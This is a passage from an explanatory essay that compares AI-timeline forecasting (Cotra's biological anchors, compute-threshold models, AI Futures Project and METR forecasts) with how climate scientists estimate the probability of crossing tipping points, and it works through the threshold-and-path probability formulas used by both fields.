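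The genome anchor also has a long horizon, but it replaces the number of parameters with the 750 million bytes of information in human DNA. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second by the billion seconds it takes to reach age 32. She then multiplied the result by 1,000, partly because AI models need far more data than people do, though she called this choice somewhat arbitrary. For the evolution anchor, she assumed our average ancestor had about as much brainpower as a nematode worm. About 10^21 such animals, each performing 10^4 FLOP per second for 10^16 seconds, would use 10^41 FLOP in total.

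| Anchor | Main assumption | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 1,000 times the computation in a brain's first 32 years | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback about every 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as DNA has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback about every 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback about once a year | 10^38 | 15% |
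| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems in our evolutionary past | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

Cotra also adjusted her distributions to account for the fact that no one had yet built transformative AI. If 10^23 FLOP, about the size of the largest training run of 2019, were enough, some company would probably have built it already. She therefore cut off every distribution below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability between 10^23 and 10^27. This raised the median for the lifetime anchor from 10^27 to the 10^28 in the table.

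The combined curve is a weighted average:

$$G(x) = \sum_i w_i \, G_i(x)$$

$G_i(x)$ is the probability that $x$ FLOP is enough if anchor $i$ is the right one, and $w_i$ is that anchor's weight. If all of each anchor's probability were at its median, the curve would reach 5% at 10^28 FLOP, 25% at 10^31, 65% at 3 × 10^34 and 90% at 10^41. The real curve is smooth, but its midpoint should also lie near the medium-horizon anchor, because Cotra put 35% on anchors that require less compute and 35% on anchors that require more or on none of the anchors being right.

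Cotra's curve levels off because she put 10% on "none of these" and assumed that, in that case, transformative AI would not arrive this century. A climate scientist's curve levels off in the same way if she thinks the AMOC may have no tipping point.

### Who set the width

Cotra chose the weights and most of the spreads herself, after discussions with two technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. She had evidence for some inputs, such as brain computation and the amount of data existing networks need, but much less for the horizon, which she called her biggest source of uncertainty.

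In one of her examples, a developer uses a share $q$ of the training data for one-second tasks, the same share of what remains for ten-second tasks, and so on up to 32-year tasks. The average horizon is 15 minutes if $q$ is 0.8 and 4.4 years if $q$ is 0.2, which changes the compute estimate by a factor of about 150,000. Nobody knew which value of $q$ was closer to the truth.

Cotra acknowledged that her weights were debatable. She put 80% on the long-horizon anchor or something requiring less compute being enough, but could see how someone might say one third. She gave 10% to "none of these" and thought 25% was defensible, but not 50%. These ranges are informal versions of the lower and upper probabilities in Kriegler's survey. Kriegler and colleagues carried their ranges through to the results, whereas Cotra mentioned hers in the text and calculated with single numbers.

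If Cotra had used one third instead of 80%, the midpoint of the curve would have moved from around 3 × 10^34 to roughly 10^38 FLOP or more, a difference of about three and a half orders of magnitude. She could understand someone holding either view.

### Cotra's revision of 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 35% probability of transformative AI by 2036, up from her 2020 estimate of 15%, and 60% by 2050. One of her main reasons for the increase was that she now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers could build the rest. She had previously been imagining AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does. Automating one field should take a smaller network and a shorter horizon, so her estimate of the required compute fell.

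A change of definition also helped remove Arctic summer sea ice from the list of tipping elements. In both cases, a reader who compared only the old and new results would overestimate how much the experts had learned about the world.

In 2022 researchers found that training data should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, so $\alpha$ should be 1 instead of 0.8. With $K$ unchanged and $P$ at 3 × 10^14, this makes Cotra's estimate about 800 times higher. The increase is strange because the researchers had found a more efficient way to train networks, which should reduce the compute needed for any given capability.

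The estimate rises because Cotra fixed the size of the network by comparison with the brain. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* argued that brains may be larger than they would need to be if data were easier to get, since an animal can double its data only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast. AI developers can collect more data much more easily, so a network far smaller than a brain might do the same work.

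### Objections to the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, an essay that Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* discusses alongside Cotra's report. He doubted that forecasters could use biological quantities to estimate how much compute an AI needs. He also expected researchers to find a new way to build AI that would make the calculation irrelevant, a change that an assumption of steady algorithmic improvement could not represent.

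Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, replies that no such break has occurred. In its view, AI has mostly kept improving along predictable curves, and reasoning models changed the slope of one trend in 2024 without starting a new paradigm. But it does credit Yudkowsky with expecting AI sooner than Cotra did.

It also defends the anchors. Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor gives almost the same date. Cotra's main mistake was expecting algorithms to improve much more slowly than they did. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she forecast. Going from the 10^23 FLOP of 2020 to 10^35 would take 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

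This is weaker evidence for the anchors than it seems. Dropping most of them barely changes the midpoint because Cotra's weights were symmetrical around the medium-horizon anchor. The lower end of the curve, which matters most for judging the risk of early arrival, depends much more on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. The corrected date of 2030 also matches only other people's forecasts and has not been confirmed by an outcome. When effective compute grows tenfold a year, a threshold estimate that is a thousand times too high makes the forecast date only three years late.

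Two other critics came closer to the actual mistake. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that a complicated model can depend on one or two roughly guessed numbers, and gave algorithmic progress as an example. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, thought the forecast was too confident because Cotra had treated inputs like algorithmic progress as fixed values. Her threshold distribution covered more than ten orders of magnitude, but her forecast was still too narrow, since she gave less than a 10% chance to transformative AI arriving as early as today's median forecasts.

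Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation where Cotra worked, made more modest claims for the method. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, he called it the best available but noted that biological anchors had little history, whereas many experts had worked on climate models for decades. He argued elsewhere that the anchors bound the date rather than pinpoint it. These arguments reasonably defend a wide curve but give readers little reason to rely on its midpoint.

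### From one threshold to many

Tom Davidson extended Cotra's method in 2023 with the Full Takeoff Model. Like Cotra, he used a distribution for the compute needed to reach full automation. He added a second distribution for the "effective FLOP gap", which is how much more effective compute it takes to automate all cognitive tasks than to automate 20% of them. His values for the gap range from roughly one to nine orders of magnitude.

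Suppose full automation takes 10^36 effective FLOP. If the gap between automating 20% of tasks and automating all of them is one order of magnitude, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^35, and the rest follow almost at once. If the gap is nine orders of magnitude, AI reaches 20% at 10^27, and a long period of partial automation follows. Two forecasters who agree on the compute needed for full automation can therefore expect very different amounts of warning.

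The gap of four orders of magnitude reflects differences between tasks, and it would exist even if forecasters knew everything. The range from one to nine orders of magnitude reflects Davidson's uncertainty about the size of that gap. A curve that rises slowly from 20% to 100% could represent either gradual automation of tasks or a forecaster's uncertainty about where a sudden switch to full automation would occur, so its author has to state which.

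Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model has the same structure, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, the small forecasting group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario. GATE still places its thresholds on effective compute and takes the requirement for full automation from biological anchors. With its median settings, it forecasts artificial general intelligence in 2034. Davidson's model originally forecast it for about 2040, but with newer data on compute and algorithms, the forecast moves to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Davidson's later work has concentrated on the feedback from automated research.

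METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also uses effective compute as its scale, but its model has far fewer parts than the AI Futures Model. One parameter, much like Davidson's gap, determines how quickly the automated share of AI research rises with effective compute, and it is one of the two that affect the date most. METR names two key uncertainties. One is how to measure algorithmic progress, and the other, which is again the threshold question, is how effective compute relates to the automation of real tasks.

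### An upper bound from scaling laws

In 2023 Epoch AI tried to estimate compute thresholds without relying on biology. Its Direct Approach uses scaling laws to predict a model's pretraining loss from compute, then uses that loss to estimate how much text a judge would have to read to tell the model's writing from a person's.

Each word gives the judge a little evidence, on average equal to $\Delta L$, the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. If the judge wants odds of $R$ to one before deciding, the number of words, or pieces of words, is about

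$$k \approx \frac{\ln R}{\Delta L}$$

For odds of 100 to one, $\ln R$ is 4.6. A model with an excess loss of 0.01 can therefore be distinguished from a human writer after about 460 words. With an excess loss of 0.001, it takes about 4,600 words, the length of a short scientific paper. The argument is that if a model's papers are indistinguishable from a scientist's, it can do the intellectual work of writing them.

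The result is an upper bound because a model may become useful long before it can pass as human. It could do good research in a style that anyone would recognise as a machine's, or use reinforcement learning to gain skills that it would learn only slowly by imitation. The jump in capability from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss, suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning is large.

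Forecasters still have to choose how long the imitation must last. If excess loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.15, reducing it tenfold takes almost seven orders of magnitude more compute, so requiring 4,600 words instead of 460 would raise the threshold by that much. The bound could also fail altogether if research depends on laboratory skills that nobody learns from reading papers.

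### Thresholds from trends in ability

AI Futures Project thinks benchmark trends now provide better evidence than comparisons with the brain. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The threshold is still an amount of effective compute. To set it, the forecasters guess what time horizon the milestone would require, extrapolate METR's time-horizon measurements to that point, and work out how much effective compute it would take to get there.

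Suppose the best horizon today is 16 hours and each doubling takes 0.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute. A horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, is seven doublings away and would take 2.1 orders of magnitude. But the forecasters think later doublings may take less compute, since AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If each doubling takes 10% less compute than the one before, seven doublings take only 1.6 orders of magnitude, and the horizon becomes infinite after 3 orders of magnitude.

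Forecasters set the required time horizon by judgement. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, cut his requirement from three years to one after the release of a single model. If horizons double every three and a half to seven months, as METR estimates, that change alone brings the date forward by about five to eleven months.

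In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added two other ways of setting the threshold, using the revenue of the leading AI company and "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They favoured uplift and assumed in a simple version that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

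$$t = \tau \, \log_2 \frac{u_{AC} - 1}{u_0 - 1}$$

Here $u_0$ is the uplift today, $u_{AC}$ is the uplift from an Automated Coder, and $\tau$ is the doubling time. Kokotajlo estimated $u_0 = 2$, $u_{AC} = 20$ and $\tau = 5$ months, which gives 21 months, or May 2028.

The evidence for these numbers is thin. Estimated uplift in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If today's uplift were 1.04, the same formula would give a date of early 2030.

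A reader of the update asked the more basic question of how to infer from a speed-up when a company could fire all its programmers, since AI could make them many times faster and still be unable to work without them. The full model tries to address this by including a possible long tail of tasks that AI learns late. The length of that tail determines when a company could do without programmers, but it is hard to infer from the current speed-up.

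All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. The forecasters admitted that they might have chosen their estimates to fit what they already believed, although they mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be, as with the climate assessments that share authors.

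AI Futures Project has also become less sure about using compute as a scale for capability. In August it replaced effective compute with the Epoch Capabilities Index as the default scale on its website, and called the idea that one number for training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught". The model still converts effective compute directly into index points, with the same number of points for each order of magnitude. Cotra, who now works at METR, discusses her software forecasts in terms of time horizons in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

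### One model, three widths

The August forecasts show how much the width of a distribution can depend on the forecaster. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead used the same model, but each chose their own settings and then adjusted the result. These are their dates for the Automated Coder, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
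| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early dates are within five months of each other, while the late ones are 40 years apart. Part of the difference comes from doubts about the model. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of data. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. These adjustments are sensible, but no measurement shows how large they should be.

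In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used a METR report to estimate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given this less than a 4% chance. The forecasters concluded that the model had been wrong, although METR's estimate was uncertain and one surprise doesn't prove that a distribution was too narrow. All of them now expect AI to become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

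They reached that date mainly by extrapolating several measures, including staff reports of uplift and the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic. They also used a version of the compute model that kept only the simulations consistent with METR's estimate, so the compute threshold is now one of several inputs.

The blogger titotal criticised an earlier version of AI Futures Project's timelines model and recommended plans that would still work if AI developed very differently from any forecast. The group's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agrees that nobody should trust the model completely, but argues that intuition with a model is better than intuition alone. The model lets critics see which guess produces which date, but it doesn't make the guesses more accurate. Percentiles stated to the month can wrongly suggest that it does.

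### The anchors and the models of 2026

Cotra's distribution is in FLOP at 2020 algorithmic efficiency, so comparing it with current models requires adjusting for algorithmic progress. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. If efficiency had tripled every year since 2020, that would be equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP at 2020 efficiency, and GATE's slower rates give about 10^28. These estimates are close to the median for the lifetime anchor and at least two orders of magnitude below the median for the short-horizon anchor. Most of Cotra's probability therefore lies above the adjusted compute of recent models.

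By mid-August 2026, AI systems had earned a perfect score at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra's review of her own predictions. They still could not organise a wedding for 100 guests without help. World economic growth also had not risen from about 3% to 30% a year, the kind of change Cotra had in mind in 2020, so by that standard AI had not yet reached the threshold.

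Cotra's assumption about model size looks more doubtful. She now estimates that a frontier model performs perhaps 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or piece of a word. At four tokens a second, about the speed at which people read, that is 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per second, about 1/6,000 of the 10^16 she assumed for a transformative model and roughly equal to a mouse's brain on her 2020 scale. In 2020 she thought it possible but quite unlikely that a network running at 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per second would be enough for a transformative model.

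The evidence on horizons is harder to interpret. Cotra's horizon is the time between pieces of feedback in training, not the length of the tasks a trained model can do. Astral Codex Ten instead goes by task length, and considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out because AI can already do tasks that take people several seconds but is not yet transformative. Developers pretrain language models by having them predict one token at a time, and the trained models can now complete tasks that take people hours. Reinforcement learning on longer tasks accounts for part of this, but skills learned from quick feedback seem to have carried over to longer work better than Cotra's weights implied.

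## Combining a threshold distribution with a projected path

Cotra and climate scientists use the same calculation to combine a threshold distribution with a projected path. Cotra used a forecast of affordable compute to get a date, and climate scientists use a projection of warming to get a risk.

### The crossing formula

Let $\Theta$ be the unknown threshold and $X(t)$ the level of the driving variable at time $t$. If the driving variable only ever rises, the world has crossed the threshold by time $t$ when $X(t)$ has reached $\Theta$. A forecaster who knew the path exactly could read the probability off the threshold curve $G$. When the path is uncertain too, she averages the height of the curve over the levels the driving variable might have reached:

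$$P(\text{crossed by } t) = \int G(x)\, f_t(x)\, dx$$

Here $f_t(x)$ is the probability density of $X(t)$, which is high for likely levels and low for unlikely ones.

The integral has a simple answer if the threshold and the path are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The world has crossed the threshold if the margin $X(t) - \Theta$ is positive. The mean of this margin is the difference between the two means. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, because an error in either quantity shifts the margin. So

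$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_X - \mu_\Theta}{\sqrt{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_\Theta^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below the point $z$ standard deviations above its mean. It is 50% when $z$ is 0, 84% when $z$ is 1 and 98% when $z$ is 2. Engineers use the same formula to calculate the chance that the load on a beam exceeds its strength.

For Greenland, the 2022 assessment's range extends further above the best estimate than below it. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the threshold is normal, suits this shape. With a median of 1.5 °C and a standard deviation of 0.40 in the natural logarithm, 90% of the probability lies between about 0.8 and 2.9 °C, close to the published range. Suppose that warming in 2100 has a median of 2.8 °C and a log standard deviation of 0.20, so that 90% of its probability lies between 2.0 and 3.9 °C. Then

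$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln 2.8 - \ln 1.5}{\sqrt{0.20^2 + 0.40^2}}\right) = \Phi(1.40) \approx 0.92$$

On these numbers, warming has a 92% chance of passing Greenland's threshold by 2100, although most of the ice would still be there.

The numbers in the AI example are invented. Suppose a forecaster thinks that automating AI research takes 10^30 effective FLOP, with a standard deviation of 2.5 OOM. The leading developer is now at 10^27 and gains 1 OOM a year, so the central projection after five years is 10^32, with a standard deviation of 1.5 OOM. Working in OOM,

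$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{32 - 30}{\sqrt{1.5^2 + 2.5^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.69) \approx 0.75$$

If effective compute grows half as fast, the central projection is only 10^29.5 and the probability falls to 0.43.

This forecaster's curve also puts 12% of the probability below 10^27, which the developer has already reached. If AI has plainly not automated its own research, she should remove that 12% and rescale the rest, much as Cotra cut off her distributions below 10^23 FLOP. The two probabilities then fall to 72% and 36%. The Greenland curve already reaches 43% at 1.4 °C of warming, but scientists can't remove that 43%, because an ice sheet that has passed its threshold looks much like one that hasn't.

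### How much each uncertainty contributes

| | Greenland | AI (invented numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of crossing | 92% | 75% |
| If the path were certain to follow its median | 94% | 79% |
| If the threshold were certain to be at its median | Over 99% | 91% |
| Threshold's share of the variance | 80% | 74% |

In both examples, most of the uncertainty comes from the threshold. In a real AI forecast, the threshold's share could easily be larger than 74%, since Cotra's threshold distribution covered more than ten orders of magnitude.

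Leaving out the uncertainty about the threshold can turn a probability into a yes or no. One part of *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management* uses only the most probable values, which are a Greenland threshold of 1.6 °C and 3 °C of eventual warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide. Warming stays below the threshold with a target of 1.5 °C and exceeds it with targets of 2 or 2.5 °C. On the lognormal curve used here, the probability of crossing is 50% at 1.5 °C and 76% at 2 °C.

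A single assumption about the threshold can also move an AI forecast by about two decades. AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters, and METR points out that one of them could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less effort than the last, and therefore how far away the milestone is. In METR's own eight-parameter model, the date depends mainly on the speed of automation, which is part of the threshold, and on how quickly software research runs into diminishing returns, which affects the path.

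Accounting for a large share of the variance doesn't make the threshold more important for policy, because governments and companies can mostly only learn about the threshold, whereas they can change the path. In the AI example, halving the growth rate lowers the probability from 75% to 43%, even though the path accounts for only about a quarter of the variance.

### When path and threshold share an error

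The formula assumes that the threshold and the path are independent, which is doubtful when both are measured in effective compute. Suppose a forecaster believes effective compute has grown by 1 OOM a year, 0.7 from physical compute and 0.3 from better algorithms. Over the same period, the best capability score has risen by 14 points a year, so each OOM seems to be worth 14 points. She thinks a milestone is 42 points away, which is 3 OOM, so she expects AI to reach it in three years.

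Now suppose she was wrong about algorithms, and they actually contributed 0.6 OOM a year. Effective compute then grew by 1.3 OOM a year. Each OOM corresponds to only 10.8 points, so the milestone is 3.9 OOM away, and AI still reaches it in three years. Correcting her error increases the growth rate and the distance to the threshold in the same proportion. A simulation that drew the two separately would sometimes pair fast growth with a nearby threshold, and would produce early dates that her evidence doesn't support.

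With a correlation of $\rho$ between path and threshold, the variance of the margin becomes

$$\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_\Theta^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_X\sigma_\Theta$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5 in the invented AI example, the probability of crossing rises from 75% to 82% with fast growth and falls from 43% to 41% with slow growth. A positive correlation narrows the margin's distribution and so moves the probability away from 50%. A negative correlation does the opposite, and might arise if AI research proved easier than expected, so that algorithms improved faster and AI needed less effective compute to take over the work.

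The error cancels only when the forecaster infers the threshold from past trends. Cotra based her threshold on the brain and stated it in FLOP at 2020 algorithmic efficiency, so it did not change when algorithms improved faster than she had expected, and the whole error went into her forecast date. Climate scientists have less trouble with shared errors of this kind because they measure temperature independently of how much ice has melted.

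### Sixteen tipping elements and five scenarios

*High probability of triggering climate tipping points under current policies* (Deutloff, Held and Lenton, 2025) combines thresholds and paths for all 16 tipping elements in the 2022 assessment. It uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values for the uncertain quantities and counts how often warming passes the threshold. This method works for distributions of any shape.

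They treated the assessment's minimum, best estimate and maximum for each element as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. They then used software to fit 17 types of curve to each element and kept the closest fit, which was lognormal for eight elements, triangular for four, normal for three and another type for the last.

Five of the curves, including the one for the AMOC, matched the percentiles perfectly. Four had typical errors of more than 0.2 °C. West Antarctica's curve reaches 95% at 2.3 °C instead of 3 °C, and the curve for the low-lying basins under East Antarctica's ice reaches it at 4.6 °C instead of 6 °C. Deutloff and colleagues accepted these errors because the percentiles were somewhat speculative. That seems reasonable, but the errors affect the results. Under the middle scenario, West Antarctica has a higher probability of tipping than Greenland, even though their thresholds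 have the same best estimate and maximum in the assessment, and West Antarctica's has the higher minimum.

For the path, they used FaIR, a climate model with only six equations that converts emissions into global temperature. They ran it 5,000 times to the year 2500 for each of five emissions scenarios, giving each run a different plausible climate response and drawing a new threshold for every element. With 5,000 runs, the typical chance error in a probability is below one percentage point, so any serious errors come from the inputs.

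They calculated the probabilities in two ways, because nobody knows how long warming has to stay above a threshold before tipping becomes inevitable. Under instantaneous triggering, an element counts as triggered as soon as warming passes its threshold. Under equilibrium triggering, it counts only if the average temperature between 2400 and 2500 is above the threshold. These are the averages over the 16 elements, leaving out any extra warming from elements that have tipped:

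| Scenario | Emissions | Equilibrium triggering | Instantaneous triggering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1-1.9 | Very low | 11% | 26% |
| SSP1-2.6 | Low | 26% | 37% |
| SSP2-4.5 | Intermediate, closest to current policies | 62% | 64% |
| SSP3-7.0 | High | 91% | 91% |
| SSP5-8.5 | Very high | 95% | 95% |

SSP2-4.5 leads to a median of 2.8 °C of warming in 2100. Under this scenario, the 16 tipping elements have an average probability of 62% of being triggered, so the expected number triggered is about ten. Nine of them have a probability above 50%. The chance that at least one is triggered would be higher than 62%.

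The probabilities are mostly well above those from the 2009 expert elicitation. Economists later reduced the experts' lower and upper probabilities to single averages, which Deutloff and colleagues compared with their own equilibrium results:

| Element | 2009 elicitation, medium warming | SSP2-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AMOC | 22% | 39% |
| Greenland ice sheet | 52% | 93% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 34% | 96% |
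| Amazon rainforest | 48% | 44% |

They attribute the differences mainly to research published since 2009. The two sets of numbers also cover different periods, since the experts considered warming up to 2200.

The calculation assumes that every element can tip. It gives Barents Sea ice, which may have no tipping point, a probability above 90% under SSP2-4.5. If there were only an 80% chance that the AMOC can tip, its probability of tipping would fall from 39% to 31%. Some runs of this version of FaIR also have an implausibly high climate sensitivity to carbon dioxide, which may raise the probabilities slightly. The emissions after 2100 are simple extensions of the scenarios and are not based on an economic model.

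### Overshoot

Suppose an element's threshold is 1.6 °C, and warming peaks at 1.8 °C before settling at 1.2 °C. The element tips under instantaneous triggering, because the crossing formula then compares the threshold with peak warming. It doesn't tip under equilibrium triggering, which uses the final level of warming instead.

In the high-emissions scenarios, warming keeps rising, so peak and final warming are the same and the two methods agree. Under SSP1-1.9, warming falls after its peak, and the average probability is 26% using peak warming but 11% using final warming. The true value should lie between the two if the tipping elements don't affect one another. The estimates are therefore least certain for the scenarios that governments say they are aiming for.

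Paul Ritchie, who led a recent review of tipping risks, expects warming to exceed 1.5 °C in the late 2020s or 2030s, according to The Ecologist's *Climate nears tipping points*. He said many tipping elements could still avoid tipping if the peak is low and the overshoot is short.

Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025), in *Climate tipping is not instantaneous*, estimated how much difference the duration makes. They combined the 2022 assessment's thresholds with its estimates of how long each element takes to tip:

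| Peak warming | Elements that tip if warming stays at the peak | Elements that tip after 100 years above 1.5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 4–7 | 2–4 |
| 3 °C | 8–11 | Most likely 4 |

It may be possible to avoid tipping any of them if warming stays above 1.5 °C for less than 30 years and peaks below 2.5 °C. Using central estimates, Ritchie and colleagues found that Greenland's ice sheet responds so slowly that it tips only after more than 10,000 years above 1.5 °C. *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet* (2023) used detailed ice-sheet models and put the threshold between 1.7 and 2.3 °C. It also found that much of the ice loss was avoidable even after a peak of 6 °C, provided that warming fell below 1.5 °C within a few centuries, though temporary melting could still raise the sea by several metres.

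There is also a mathematical limit on how long a system can stay above a fold and still return. For an overshoot that starts and stops abruptly, Enache, Kozak and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations*, derived the longest safe duration:

$$T = \frac{2}{\sqrt{H}}\arctan\frac{1}{\sqrt{H}}$$

$H$ is how far the forcing rises above the threshold, divided by how far below it the forcing was before and will be afterwards. $T$ is in units set by the system's own speed. The forcing can safely stay above the threshold for 5.1 units of time when $H$ is 0.2, but for only 0.38 when $H$ is 5. An older rule for small overshoots, in which the safe time is inversely proportional to the square root of $H$, would allow about 1.4 units when $H$ is 5, almost four times the safe time.

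These results are encouraging for ice sheets but less so for the AMOC, because they depend on the threshold being a fixed temperature. In some simulations, the AMOC collapsed at a much lower temperature under fast warming than under slow warming.

### The chance of losing at least one of four

In *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* (2024), Tessa Möller and colleagues explicitly modeled how long tipping takes. They simulated Greenland, West Antarctica, the AMOC and the Amazon, each with an equation much like the one for $x$ that illustrates a fold. They ran 11,000 combinations of thresholds, timescales and interactions under ten emissions pathways, each with nine possible temperature trajectories, for a total of 990,000 simulations.

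In one pathway, the world follows the policies of 2020 until 2100 and then cuts emissions until warming returns to 1.5 °C. Median warming peaks at 3.3 °C. The chance that at least one of the four elements has tipped is 45% by 2300 and 76% in the very long run. If countries meet the pledges they had made by 2020 and later return to 1.5 °C, the risk by 2300 is 30%.

Tipping risk rises faster at higher peak temperatures. Each additional 0.1 °C adds 1 to 1.5 percentage points to the risk by 2300 for peaks below 2 °C, and more than 3 for peaks above 2.5 °C. Even staying at 1.5 °C without an overshoot leads to a long-run risk above 50%, mainly because the ice sheets have time to respond.

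Deutloff and colleagues put the probability that Greenland's ice sheet tips at 93%, while in the simulations by Möller and colleagues its risk by 2300 stays below 11%. The two results are compatible because Deutloff and colleagues count an ice sheet as tipped once its eventual loss is settled, whereas Möller and colleagues count it only once it is about halfway to its new state. The pathways Möller and colleagues use also bring temperatures back down. Anyone who quotes a tipping probability therefore has to say whether it refers to triggering the change or to the change itself.

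Möller and colleagues report the 45% with a range of 23% to 71%, which is a useful way to present the two uncertainties. The 45% is for median warming, and the ends of the range are for the 10th and 90th percentiles of warming. Each figure already includes uncertainty about the thresholds, so the range reflects only uncertainty about the path. In the same format, the invented AI forecast would be 79%, with a range of 51% to 94%.

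### A risk for every year above a threshold

Climate economists often replace the unknown threshold with a hazard rate, a chance of tipping in each year that depends on the temperature. In *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015), Cai, Judd and Lontzek set the probability that an element gets through year $t$ without tipping at

$$\exp\{-\lambda \max(0,\, T_t - T_0)\}$$

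There is no risk of tipping below the temperature $T_0$, and above it the risk grows with every degree, at a rate set by $\lambda$. The model uses this instead of a sharp threshold because temperatures can fall as well as rise. With a sharp threshold, any crossing would make the element tip, even if the world cooled again straight away.

Suppose $T_0$ is 1 °C and $\lambda$ is 0.003. A century at 2 °C then carries a 26% risk of tipping, compared with 3% for a decade. Fifty years at 3 °C carry the same risk as the century at 2 °C, because the risk depends only on the total of degrees above $T_0$ multiplied by years. A hazard rate can therefore represent the lower risk of a short overshoot without a model of the ice or the ocean.

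It also implies that an element will almost certainly tip if warming stays above $T_0$ for long enough, however small the excess. It treats all the uncertainty as aleatory, so a century at 2 °C without tipping provides no evidence that the next will be safer, even though most of the uncertainty about Greenland is epistemic. Cai and colleagues had to calibrate $\lambda$ from expert elicitations, including the one by Kriegler's team, so the change of form adds no new evidence about the risk.

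A hazard rate may suit some AI capabilities better than it suits ice sheets. If a capability depends on a new training method, each year of well-funded research is another chance to find one, and no particular amount of compute guarantees success.

### Conditional and single forecasts

The five climate scenarios come without probabilities. The 62% from Deutloff and colleagues is the average risk if emissions follow SSP2-4.5, and they do not estimate how likely that is. Emissions depend on decisions that governments have yet to make, and a government needs a separate result for each option to see what its choice would achieve. However, readers can mistake an extreme scenario for a prediction. The alarming 95% for SSP5-8.5 matters only to the extent that such high emissions are plausible.

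AI forecasters more often give one distribution of dates that already includes their expectations about investment and policy. Cotra's best guess in 2020 was about a 46% chance that the compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar, uses her distribution for the compute requirement but takes prices, spending and algorithmic progress from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median inputs lowered the probability to about 20%, and more extreme ones gave probabilities from 7% to 32%. Effective compute has since grown faster than even Cotra expected, so the new inputs moved her forecast in the wrong direction. A reader who saw only the final percentages could not have known that the disagreement was about the path.

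Some AI forecasts are partly conditional. AI Futures Project assumes in its August dates that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and METR (2026) predicts more than 99% automation of AI research by 2035 "at current rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress". But readers can't tell from a forecast made under one condition what would happen under another.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, come closer to the climate practice. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. If compute grows more slowly, algorithms soon improve more slowly too. Because time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that one growth rate is proportional to the other:

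$$\text{growth of time horizon} = c \times \text{growth of compute}$$

Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. As a check, the researchers looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with models of different sizes trained by the same methods. Time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, with a similar slope in both families. They don't consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and the line flattens somewhat at the top.

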